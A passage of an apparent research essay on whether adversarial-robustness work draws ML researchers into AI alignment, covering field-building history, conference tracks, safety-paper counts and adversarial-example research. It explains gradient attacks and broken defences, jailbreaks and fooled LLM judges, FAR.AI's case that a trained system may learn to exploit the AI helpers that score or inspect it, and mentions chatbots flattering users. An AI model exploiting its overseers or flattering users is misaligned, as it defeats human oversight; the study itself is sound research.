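The phage group had four advantages in recruiting physicists. Bohr and Schrödinger gave it prestige, the Rockefeller Foundation gave it money, Cold Spring Harbor brought people together for whole summers, and *What Is Life?* described biology in terms that physicists liked. Consciousness research had Crick's prestige and a problem that vision scientists could recognise. Drexler had publicity but few of these advantages, and a high-status chemist opposed him.

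These conditions predict whether a movement will grow better than they predict whether it will keep working on its original question. Government nanotechnology had money and prestige and grew very fast, but it differed from the phage group in who decided what counted as progress. Delbrück chose the viruses that people worked on, taught the first courses and ran the seminars, where he insisted that results fit into some clear hypothesis. He was also impatient with problems that were merely tractable. He told Harding that biochemists could go on tracing how cells convert one small molecule into another "ad infinitum" without learning how a gene copies itself. In nanotechnology, the people who controlled the funding did not share Drexler's question and had no reason to ask whether a new coating brought assemblers any closer.

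| | Phage group | Weaver's programme | Consciousness | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large question | What is a gene, and does life need new physical laws? | Can science explain and improve human behaviour? | How does the brain produce experience? | Can machines build things atom by atom? |
| Tractable problem | How phages multiply in bacteria | Applying physical and chemical tools to cells | Which brain activity accompanies seeing? | Making and measuring very small structures |
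| Who came | Physicists and biologists in about equal numbers | Chemists, physicists and biologists | Vision scientists, psychologists and philosophers | Chemists and materials scientists |
| Money and meetings | Rockefeller support; summer courses and annual meetings | Three-year project grants | Research grants; regular conferences from the 1990s | Billions of dollars from the US government |
| What happened to the question | Newcomers took up the gene; the search for new laws faded | The founder dropped it | Some took it up; it remains open | Newcomers dropped it |
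| Time | 16 years to the structure of DNA | About 5 years | More than 30 years so far | About 17 years |

Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, shows that founders can sometimes get what they want from people who don't share their aims. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, largely among scholars who favoured free markets. Muehlhauser, drawing on a history by Steven Teles, says it was then easy to publish; one scholar remembered papers that a major law review accepted four days after he had the idea. Henry Manne, who did most of the organising, ran seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges. By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended. Conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989.

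Many people in the field leaned left or simply wanted to make law more empirical, but the field still leaned right. Using the method advanced some of the founders' aims, whatever the person using it believed. Similarly, in one version of the bridge-problem argument, the research is useful in itself and nobody has to cross over into AI safety. That version requires a method that reliably advances the intended goal, and an economic analysis of bankruptcy law probably does this more reliably than a defence for an image classifier.

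Delbrück's experience also bears on whether a bridge problem teaches useful skills. He said that physicists who came to biology looking for a use for one particular technique mostly failed. Those with a broad knowledge of physics did better, because they could find an interesting problem first and then learn whatever it required. If ML is similar, a student who knows only how to attack image classifiers may be less prepared for alignment than someone with broader training.

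### Survivorship bias

People write histories of fields that succeeded, or at least failed in public. Suppose fifty groups of founders offered newcomers tractable problems and 45 of those fields disappeared. Historians would mostly study the five that survived and find a tractable problem in each, although the method had worked only one time in ten. To judge the method, someone would need a list of the fields that used it and failed, and of those that grew without it.

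No such list exists for these cases. Muehlhauser reported that the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, "often work". But he picked his cases partly for their resemblance to AI safety and partly because good sources were available, and fields that vanished early leave few sources. Frickel told Muehlhauser that researchers can learn little from case studies about the wider conditions that produce such movements. He wanted them to compare many movements systematically, but had not yet worked out how to identify them all.

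Delbrück later tried to recruit people to a second field, with less success. In the early 1950s he moved from phages to *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light, hoping that it would show how living things detect signals. He had the same talent for leading a group, far more prestige than before and the same laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor. From 1965 he ran eight summer workshops there, which each lasted about two months and drew more than 100 people in all. But in 1978 he said that nobody yet knew how the fungus could detect small differences in brightness in both very dim and very bright light. Few people outside biology have heard of the *Phycomyces* group. If the recruitment method had been the main cause of the phage group's success, the second attempt should have gone better.

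### Recruiting people to a worry about their own field

A physicist who joined the phage group hoped to make a discovery, and nobody asked him to believe that phage research was dangerous. ML researchers who move into AI safety have to accept a worry about their own field. As Hendrycks and Woodside observed, they have a motive to dismiss that worry, so they may resist it even when they would welcome an equally difficult question without it. Smalley's anger at Drexler was partly about chemistry and partly about the fear Drexler had attached to it.

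Bioethics is the closest precedent for a worry about a profession's own work. In the 1960s, organ transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised questions that most American doctors regarded as a distraction from medicine. Theologians and philosophers took them up instead. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders had supported this work with $10 million to $20 million by the end of the 1970s. None of the 94 American medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one, and bioethicists had written the textbooks.

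So the people who shared this worry spread it without first recruiting many doctors, and gained influence through courts, government commissions and teaching. Many doctors resented this and thought the newcomers lacked medical knowledge. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that in Europe medical societies had kept their authority over ethics and bioethicists remained less important. Outsiders succeeded in America because the profession had left the subject to them, and partly because the work required moral and legal argument. An outsider could draft a rule on consent without being able to transplant a heart, but making an AI system safe is much harder without knowing how to build one.

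Scientists do sometimes act on worries about their own work. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked other scientists to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species. The next year about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Biologists did not need a bridge problem because the people doing the experiments had raised the concern themselves. They also asked for a short pause and some precautions, after which everyone could go back to work.

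Crick was not among them. In 1971 Berg had asked him what he thought of one of the proposed experiments, and to Berg's surprise he had no comment. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) attributes this partly to Crick's state of mind at the time and partly to his reluctance to get involved in social and political issues. Crick had changed fields to pursue a question and would soon do so again, but he did not take up a worry about the field he had helped create.

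As Jacob remembered them, the physicists who turned to biology after 1945 were also troubled by the bomb, and some left physics because of it. Their move helped molecular biology but did nothing to make nuclear weapons safer. An ML researcher convinced that AI is dangerous could likewise leave the field, which would be a success for whoever changed the researcher's mind but not for AI safety.

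## Did machine learning conferences accept safety as a subject?

Professional incentives can draw researchers into alignment only if conferences will publish work on it. Conferences can accept a subject in several ways, and some help researchers more than others. A workshop lets researchers present early results and meet people with the same interests, but its papers count for little when students look for jobs. Adding the subject to the list of submission keywords lets organisers match papers to reviewers who know the topic. An award can get a paper noticed among thousands. A separate track does the most for a career, because its chairs can set their own criteria and its papers appear in the conference's main proceedings.

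### From reliability to alignment

In June 2016, the month that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, the leading ML conference ICML hosted a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Jacob Steinhardt and his co-organisers asked in their call for papers, *CfP* (2016), how to be confident that a system would keep working on new and possibly hostile inputs. Their examples were self-driving cars and surgical assistants, and they came closest to discussing long-term risk when they called for AI that was "robust and beneficial in the long run". Two of the six organisers worked at MIRI.

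The workshop moved to NIPS that December with 29 papers. CSER, a co-sponsor, said such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish.

A year later NIPS hosted a workshop with alignment in its title. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues named three central challenges, including making AI systems reliable in unforeseen situations. They listed adversarial training as one way to do that, and Ian Goodfellow gave a talk called *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*. Someone who had only worked on defending image classifiers could therefore submit a paper to an alignment workshop. David Krueger, whose colleagues in Montreal had mocked his concerns four years earlier, was one of the organisers.

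None of these calls for papers mentioned extinction. Dan Hendrycks, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Dan H, announced a workshop on ML safety at NeurIPS 2022 that he and his co-organisers believed was the first at a top ML conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. It was one of 63 workshops accepted from 106 proposals (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). The workshop offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with the existing arguments about it. The second prize suggests that the organisers did not expect many authors to do this unprompted.

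The clearest change came at AAAI, a large conference that covers all of AI. The *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* announced a new track for the 2023 conference, covering subjects such as distribution shift, anomaly detection and mathematical guarantees of safety. Its warning of "catastrophic failures" referred to systems already in use in fields such as medicine and robotics. AAAI renamed the track Safe, Robust and Responsible AI for 2024 and had a track on AI Alignment in 2025.

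That track published 66 papers in the 2025 conference proceedings (AAAI, 2025). The computer science index dblp lists 106 for the following year (*40th AAAI 2026*, 2026). This increase of about 60% is less impressive given that the number of papers under review in the main track nearly doubled, to roughly 23,000, according to AAAI (2026).

Judging by their titles, about a fifth of the 2025 alignment papers and a sixth of the 2026 ones dealt with attacks, such as jailbreaks, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. Some others had little to do with alignment as Karnofsky or Amodei would have understood it. The 2026 papers include a test of how well language models write Chinese essays, a method for diagnosing skin cancer, and a measure of how realistic 3D shapes look.

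The organisers of the next conference may have wanted to prevent this. In its call for the 2027 track, AAAI (2026) said reviewers would ask whether a paper addressed a central problem in building safe systems aligned with human values, and whether it engaged with earlier alignment research. The call lists 22 keywords, including corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off), scalable oversight and recursive self-improvement. Its stated aim is to put these questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". A doctoral student working on reward tampering in 2016 had no similar assurance that reviewers would consider the subject worth studying.

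One of the two chairs is Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped organise the NIPS workshops of 2016 and 2017. The conference will take place in Montreal.

### How much research counts as safety?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has made the broadest count of AI safety research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers released about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000. Annual output roughly quadrupled over those years, with an especially large jump in 2023. Safety's share of AI research was still about 2%, so on this measure safety grew mainly because AI research grew.

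In its more recent figures, for 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total. This implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

These numbers depend heavily on the definition of safety. ETO counted research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world "with minimal adverse side effects". That covers adversarial examples, noisy data, explainability and bias as well as alignment, so a defence for an image classifier counts as much as a method for stopping a system from tampering with its reward. Research agendas usually do not count, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably be left out. ETO labelled a sample of articles by hand, then used keywords and other clues to train a classifier to label every English-language AI article in its database.

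A smaller review shows what such a broad category can contain. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They kept 383 papers that gave the need for safe AI as a motivation, and sorted them into eight groups by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and its most cited papers were about corrigibility and about agents that can rewrite their own code.

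Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering, and that defining it by existential risk drives away people who could contribute. Their search terms made it likely that a large share of the papers they found would be about robustness, and they left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. But if their sample is roughly representative, a conference could publish a lot of safety research but very little on the problems that the bridge was supposed to lead to.

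A newer count looked at conferences specifically. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, but in a test the safety keywords alone wrongly picked out 41% of unrelated papers. So they had a language model read the title and abstract of each match and decide whether safety or ethics was its main topic. This left 6,442 papers. The four general AI and ML conferences had similar proportions:

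| Conference | Papers collected | Safety or ethics papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 602 | 5.7% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 779 | 5.5% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 406 | 5.1% |

Slightly more than half of the 6,442 papers matched at least one safety keyword. The matching papers made up about 3.4% of all papers at the twelve conferences, and they too include work on robustness and interpretability. Hendrycks had hoped to win over more than a third of the field.

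### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to know whether people who study safety work with people who study AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They gave each paper a score:

score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper scored 1 if it used only safety terms and 0 if it used only ethics terms. The researchers scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

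Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, used terms from both lists. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities, which Roytburg and Miller took as a sign that contact depends on a few people.

Some of their other results make the divide look smaller. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 1% still lay on 53% of the chains, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network, not the divide. They could connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs in five steps or fewer, which is below the 21.5% under random labels but above the 15% for pairs within ethics. And 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both lists at some point. The data give stronger support to the claim that joint papers are rare than to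 the claim that hardly anyone works on both subjects.

The study did not measure how often safety researchers work with the rest of the ML field, which matters more for the bridge-problem argument. But it does suggest a difficulty for recruiters, which is that working on neighbouring problems is not enough to bring people with different concerns together. The two communities share some technical interests, such as explaining why a model gave a particular answer, but they still mostly publish separately.

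### Leaving the conferences

Many alignment researchers were losing interest in conferences even as the conferences were becoming more open to alignment work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the research moving to AI companies and non-profits, with results appearing instead in preprints and on forums such as LessWrong. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of this research.

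Speed is one reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". AAAI's 2027 timetable is consistent with this. Authors had to submit by 21 August 2026 and could expect a decision on 30 November, more than two months before the conference. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI added that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a conference. Researchers who expect human-level AI within a couple of years have even less patience with writing papers.

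In 2023, Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at ML conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write ML papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

The publication Transformer reports that from about 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything that might look bad, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

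Counts of conference papers therefore miss a lot of alignment research and include a lot of work that has little to do with it. The move away from conferences also weakens one premise of the bridge-problem argument, because conference papers matter less to someone who can get a job at a non-profit by writing a good forum post. They still matter to doctoral students and professors, who were the intended recruits and who are less likely to come across alignment research published elsewhere.

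Research quality also suffers. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability barely engage with academic venues and so often reinvent existing methods. Reviewers from outside the alignment community might have caught the duplication, although reviewing at ML conferences has become so poor that ICML had to condemn the use of ChatGPT to write reviews.

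### Bridge problems or language models?

The timing partly supports each explanation. The workshops of 2016 and 2017 came years before ChatGPT, and AAAI invited papers on safe and robust AI a few months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Conferences did not need capable language models to accept robustness and reliability as subjects, and the number of papers on them was already growing quickly.

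Workshops on neighbouring problems had been running since 2016, but Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. AAAI adopted the word "alignment" only after ChatGPT came out, and ETO's count jumped in 2023. The titles of 20 of the 66 papers in AAAI's first alignment track mentioned language models or versions of them that also process images.

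Language models also gave researchers ordinary professional reasons to work on alignment. In 2016 a student who wanted to study a system that pursued the wrong goal had to build an artificial environment. After 2022 anyone could open a chatbot and see it flatter its user or ignore its developer's rules, and companies wanted to fix this behavior. Researchers could now publish work on alignment without having to approach it through image classifiers.

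The earlier work gave the alignment track at least one of its chairs and some of its subject matter, such as jailbreaks, which are adversarial attacks on language models. But conferences would probably have accepted alignment as a subject once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, even if nobody had organised a workshop in 2016. Bridge problems contributed more to the acceptance of robustness, and to having some experienced people ready when interest in alignment grew.

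## What did adversarial examples research teach the people it drew in?

Researchers who came to alignment through adversarial examples had usually gained their experience on the narrow problem of defending image classifiers against very small changes to the pixels.

### The standard problem

A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Under a common version of the rules, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, which is 8/255 of the full range. The attacker starts with an image *x* whose correct label is *y*, and looks for the change δ that makes the model most wrong:

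maximise L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Here θ stands for the numbers the model learned in training, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to find a damaging change:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, *x*, *y*))

The gradient, ∇ₓL, shows whether raising each number in the image would increase or reduce the loss. The attacker ignores the gradient's size and moves every number by the full allowance, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

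A simple linear model shows why this works. Suppose the model multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. The attack lowers the total by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is how many numbers there are. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If the average weight is 0.05 and a photograph of a cat scores 3, the attack changes the total by

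8/255 × 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 4.8

The score falls from 3 to −1.8, and the model no longer classifies the image as a cat. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, they would typically move the score by only about 0.09, so a model can handle noise easily and still fail badly against an attacker. Goodfellow and his co-authors found this in an experiment on handwritten digits. A network trained on noisy images got 86% to 90% of adversarial images wrong, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial images.

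Deep networks are not linear, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behaved less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, which contradicts a basic assumption of Goodfellow's explanation. The example shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

The defender's task is to find parameters that keep the loss low even after the worst change the rules allow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

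minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ], with the maximum over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where E means the average over images. The inner part is the attack and the outer part is the defence. In practice the defender takes some training images, finds a very damaging change to each, adjusts the model to label the altered images correctly, and repeats. This is adversarial training, but with a stronger attack than Goodfellow's. Mądry's team took many small steps instead of one large one, and after each step brought back any number that had moved too far.

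Mądry and colleagues restarted this attack 100,000 times on each of several images and nearly always ended with a similar loss. They took this as evidence that no other attack using gradients would do much better. Under attack, their best model for handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate, while accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, was 46%. They wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited other researchers to try to break theirs.

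### An opponent and a cheap score

This problem offered a doctoral student in 2016 nearly everything that a project on reward tampering would have lacked. The score was the share of test images that a model still labelled correctly under attack. It was cheap to calculate because a small enough change cannot turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the original labels stay correct and researchers don't have to pay people to check thousands of altered images. In a 2018 keynote, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow called this game "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient.

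He also thought the subject had arrived at the right time. Until about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that few researchers cared about mistakes caused on purpose.

Attacks were also easy to build. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, while an attack adjusts the image to increase it, using the same mathematics and much the same software. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Nicholas Carlini said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. As a computer security researcher, he found this surprising, because people usually have to find faults in ordinary software one at a time.

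A student could write a paper by raising the score with a new defence or lowering someone else's with a new attack. Each successful attack reopened the problem, so researchers could keep publishing until someone solved it.

### Thousands of papers, few working defences

Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. It had more than 1,000 papers in November 2019, according to a page of recommended reading (Carlini, 2018). The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, where the university announced a continuation. By 1 September 2026 the university had added 2,806 more, about eight a day.

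Waseda's researchers use a classifier to choose the papers, and it selects broadly. The additions for August 2026 include papers on clothing that hides its wearer from cameras, attacks on chest X-ray models, and written instructions that hijack robots. They also include a test of how well software detects AI-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, which is at best loosely related. Even so, interest in the subject clearly continued after language models arrived.

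The defences did much less well. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Carlini and his collaborators had already shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors reported. One of the Carlini studies covered defences from a single leading conference, ICLR 2018. Most of these had only made the gradient harder to follow, a fault Goodfellow and Papernot had described a year earlier as gradient masking, and slightly modified attacks got through.

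Carlini then helped write detailed advice on how to test a defence, and expected things to improve. He and three colleagues, including Mądry, spent two months on thirteen newer defences that looked interesting, and broke all of them. Carlini (2020) recounted in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that these defences were failing in the same way as earlier ones. The inventors knew about gradient masking and had argued at length that their own defences did not depend on it, which worried him most.

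There was some progress in how researchers tested their work. All but three of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat that particular defence and not just a standard attack from a library. But the attacks were too weak. Carlini gave three reasons why such papers kept appearing:

- Testing a defence properly is hard, especially for people from ML who have not learned to think like security researchers.
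- Each of the main ML conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defences at a time and had too few expert reviewers, so some bad ones were bound to get through.
- Someone who has spent six months building a defence has no incentive to break it, because conferences rarely accept negative results.

The problem persisted into 2024, when Carlini gave a talk demonstrating an attack on a defence published that year at one of the top computer security conferences. The model labelled 92% of ordinary images correctly. When he ran the inventors' own attack, which should have lowered accuracy, it rose to 100% on the images he tested. He then changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

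He conceded that anyone can find bad papers, so he also looked at the best ones. In 2020 the top scores on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack were rising steadily enough to suggest about 90% by 2024, but they levelled off. Larger images were also difficult. FAR.AI's *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* reported that a leading 2022 defence on ImageNet classified 74% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 43% after changes of at most 4/255. The best undefended models reached 91% on ordinary pictures. In 2025 *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, still described the problem of small changes as largely unsolved.

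### Criticism from inside the field

Justin Gilmer and his co-authors, including Goodfellow, asked whether solving adversarial examples would make anyone safer. Many papers presented small changes to images as a security threat, so the group looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make an unnoticeable change, but did not find one.

The most common example was a stop sign altered to confuse a self-driving car. An attacker who wanted to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Either method would take less skill and would work every time. People who illegally stream boxing matches do try to fool copyright software, but their viewers don't mind if the picture is obviously cropped.

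The limit on pixel changes also fits human vision poorly. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by far more than 8, although a person would hardly notice. The group tested Mądry's model for handwritten digits, the best available at the time, with changes that broke the usual rules but left the digit readable. When they altered only the background, the model got every image wrong. Another attack drew a random line across the image and typically needed about six attempts to fool the model.

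Their simplest objection was what they called the test set attack, in which an attacker submits unaltered images until the model makes a mistake. Many defences make this easier because they reduce accuracy on ordinary images. FAR.AI reported that one defence lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs of faces from 99.43% to 94%, so the attack would succeed about ten times as often.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about this and wrote his own passage in the paper. He argued that for security, the number of mistakes matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and use them against other models. How much ordinary accuracy to give up for a defence depends on how often attackers appear. For one defence he cited, the loss was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

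Goodfellow agreed that the standard problem was not a model of real security, but he had hoped that somebody might find a simple method that did well on small changes and also worked on the larger, messier ones that are hard to score. By 2018 the best results came from training directly on the score, and the defences did not work outside the rules they had been trained on. He called this a "disappointing outcome".

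In 2019 the ML researcher Catherine Olsson explained to alignment researchers that an unsolved research problem is not the same as a real-world threat. She thought ML experts usually knew this but journalists and policy people often missed it. She compared adversarial examples research with the logic-based research that MIRI favoured, because people in both fields had trouble explaining why their work mattered. Researchers in both fields studied simplified problems, hoping to learn something that would later help with real ones.

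Gilmer's criticism is therefore very damaging to papers that promised security, but less so to adversarial examples as a bridge problem. Alignment researchers also study artificial cases, and a bridge problem only has to lead people towards alignment. Goodfellow's disappointment is a more serious objection to the bridge argument, because if a defence against small changes to pixels fails against a line drawn across a digit, there is little reason to expect it to make a much more capable system safe.

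### Which skills carried over

The most useful skill was adaptive evaluation. Researchers who had watched defences fail knew to work out how someone who had read the paper on a new defence would attack it, and to try that attack before believing the result. Language models need the same testing, since a jailbreak can be as simple as adding a string of odd characters or asking for a bedtime story. According to Rando and colleagues, several language-model defences looked more effective in their first tests than they were, as image defences had.

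Carlini himself connected this research to catastrophic risk. In slides for a talk, Carlini (2023) quoted a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, then asked whether adversarial techniques could test alignment. He later explained that they might help even without a human attacker, because a model is unlikely to start deceiving its users by chance if somebody trying hard to make it do so cannot. Attacks are therefore a way to estimate the worst case. The quality of the estimate depends on the strength of the attack, since a weak attacker's failure proves very little.

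People also learned to recognise a bad test. Gilmer's group described a warning sign they called hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. An attacker who can see inside a model can always ignore that information and act like one who cannot, so the better-informed attacker should never do worse. If it appears to do worse, the test is flawed. This check isn't specific to images and applies just as well to a test of whether a model is hiding something.

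The standard methods carried over less well to language models. Gradients are less useful against text than against images, and Rando and colleagues reported that people still found better attacks than automated methods did. Researchers also lost their agreed way of scoring results. An image of a cat has a correct label, but they have no formula for whether an answer is harmful, so they often ask another language model to judge, and that model can also be fooled. A developer could even build the same judge into the defence and block every answer it flags, which would get a perfect score without making the system safe against harmful answers the judge misses.

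Carlini said he could tell in two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model. He conceded that text might be easier to defend because there are far fewer possible inputs, but said that even then nobody would know whether a defence had succeeded. Rando and colleagues also mentioned the more hopeful view that preventing one kind of behaviour may be simpler than getting every label right.

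Work on image classifiers also gave people little practice in deciding what a system should do, because the dataset supplied the correct answers. In alignment, much of the difficulty is in saying what the designers want.

It is uncertain how many researchers learned even the useful skills. Carlini's thirteen defences were not a random sample, but their inventors were published specialists, and most had tried to attack their own defences but did it poorly. The people who developed the best judgement seem to have been a fairly small group who broke other people's defences. A student could spend years raising a score that later turned out wrong and still have a good publication record. So the premise that bridge problems teach useful skills holds better for attackers than for defenders, although most of the incentives Carlini described applied to defenders. In slides for a talk, Carlini (2021)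 urged researchers to study real systems and wrote that he cared less about whether a defence was robust than about whether "we learn something new".

### Why robustness might matter for alignment itself

FAR.AI's *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argued in 2023 that the original problem still mattered, because most plans for aligning a powerful AI system depend on other AI systems. These helpers might score the main system's behaviour during training or check it for signs of danger, and the main system might learn to fool them. Hendrycks had made this argument about learned measures of human values, and FAR.AI extended it to other methods. It rated each by whether the main system would be able to exploit its helper and whether it would have an incentive to do so. The ratings, which FAR.AI called subjective, included these:

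| Alignment method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a learned model of what people reward | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI to help people supervise AI | Medium | High | High |
| Training a system to imitate people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Using tools to inspect or test a system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

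The incentive is strongest when the main system is trained on the helper's score. Ordinary training will reinforce whatever raises that score, even if the main system doesn't plan to exploit the helper or have any information about it. The incentive is weaker when a tool only inspects the finished system, but some remains if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes.

More capable helpers may still make such mistakes, because superhuman average performance does not guarantee safety against a determined attacker. FAR.AI's researchers tested this with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They trained an opponent specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The attack also worked on other Go programs. Go should have favoured the defender,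 because a program that learns to win has already trained against an adversary. The result does not show that every capable system will be equally fragile.

FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI becomes transformative, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. It considered the problem solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if the system still made small mistakes.

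This supports the claim that adversarial examples are closely related to alignment, but it is not a strong reason to send more people to work on them. FAR.AI noted that the problem had already received a lot of attention and that progress had been modest. It was more enthusiastic about designing alignment methods that would still work when some of the models involved were vulnerable, which few people were studying. In 2024, Carlini similarly advised alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

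## Did researchers who came for the problems take up catastrophic risk?

A researcher has crossed over, in the sense that the bridge-problem argument needs, only if four things are true:

1. The researcher began without much concern about catastrophic risk.
2. The researcher worked on a bridge problem.
3. The researcher later took up work on catastrophic risk.
4. The bridge problem was part of the reason for the change.

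The first condition rules out people who chose robustness because they were already worried about catastrophic risk, and the fourth rules out people who would have changed direction anyway. Dan Hendrycks shows why the first is needed. He went into AI to reduce existential risk, after considering a career in trading to donate his earnings, and he used bridge problems to recruit other people. Because he published on robustness as a doctoral student and now directs the Center for AI Safety, a list of his papers and jobs would wrongly suggest that his robustness work led him to take up catastrophic risk.

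| Group | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Already concerned | Hendrycks, David Krueger, Victoria Krakovna |
| Crossed over, at least in part | Nicholas Carlini, probably Aleksander Mądry, possibly Zico Kolter |
| Stayed with the bridge problem | Presumably most authors of papers on adversarial examples |
| Went to capabilities work | Mądry, after his time on catastrophic risk |

Few researchers publicly explain why they changed direction, and hardly any explain why they didn't. The well-documented careers are therefore mostly those of researchers who changed.

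### People who were already concerned

On the FAR.AI panel *Current Issues in AI Safety*, the speakers described how they came to the subject. Krueger had been thinking about existential risk for more than 15 years. He had assumed advanced AI was centuries away until he took Geoffrey Hinton's online course in 2012, which persuaded him that deep learning might produce it in his lifetime. Krakovna read about the danger on the forum LessWrong as a graduate student at Harvard.

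The other two speakers came from outside computer science. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, got involved through her son, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was studying with Stuart Russell. Robert Trager, a political scientist, was struck by the success of the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, but turned down a friend who wanted him to switch fields. He changed his mind in 2019 after visiting researchers in Oxford. He liked them, and disagreed with much of what they said about politics.

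None of the four began with a bridge problem. They are a tiny sample, and Hadfield and Trager work mainly on governance, but their accounts show that a friend or relative can do a lot to interest a researcher in catastrophic risk without a bridge problem.

### Mądry, Kolter and Raghunathan

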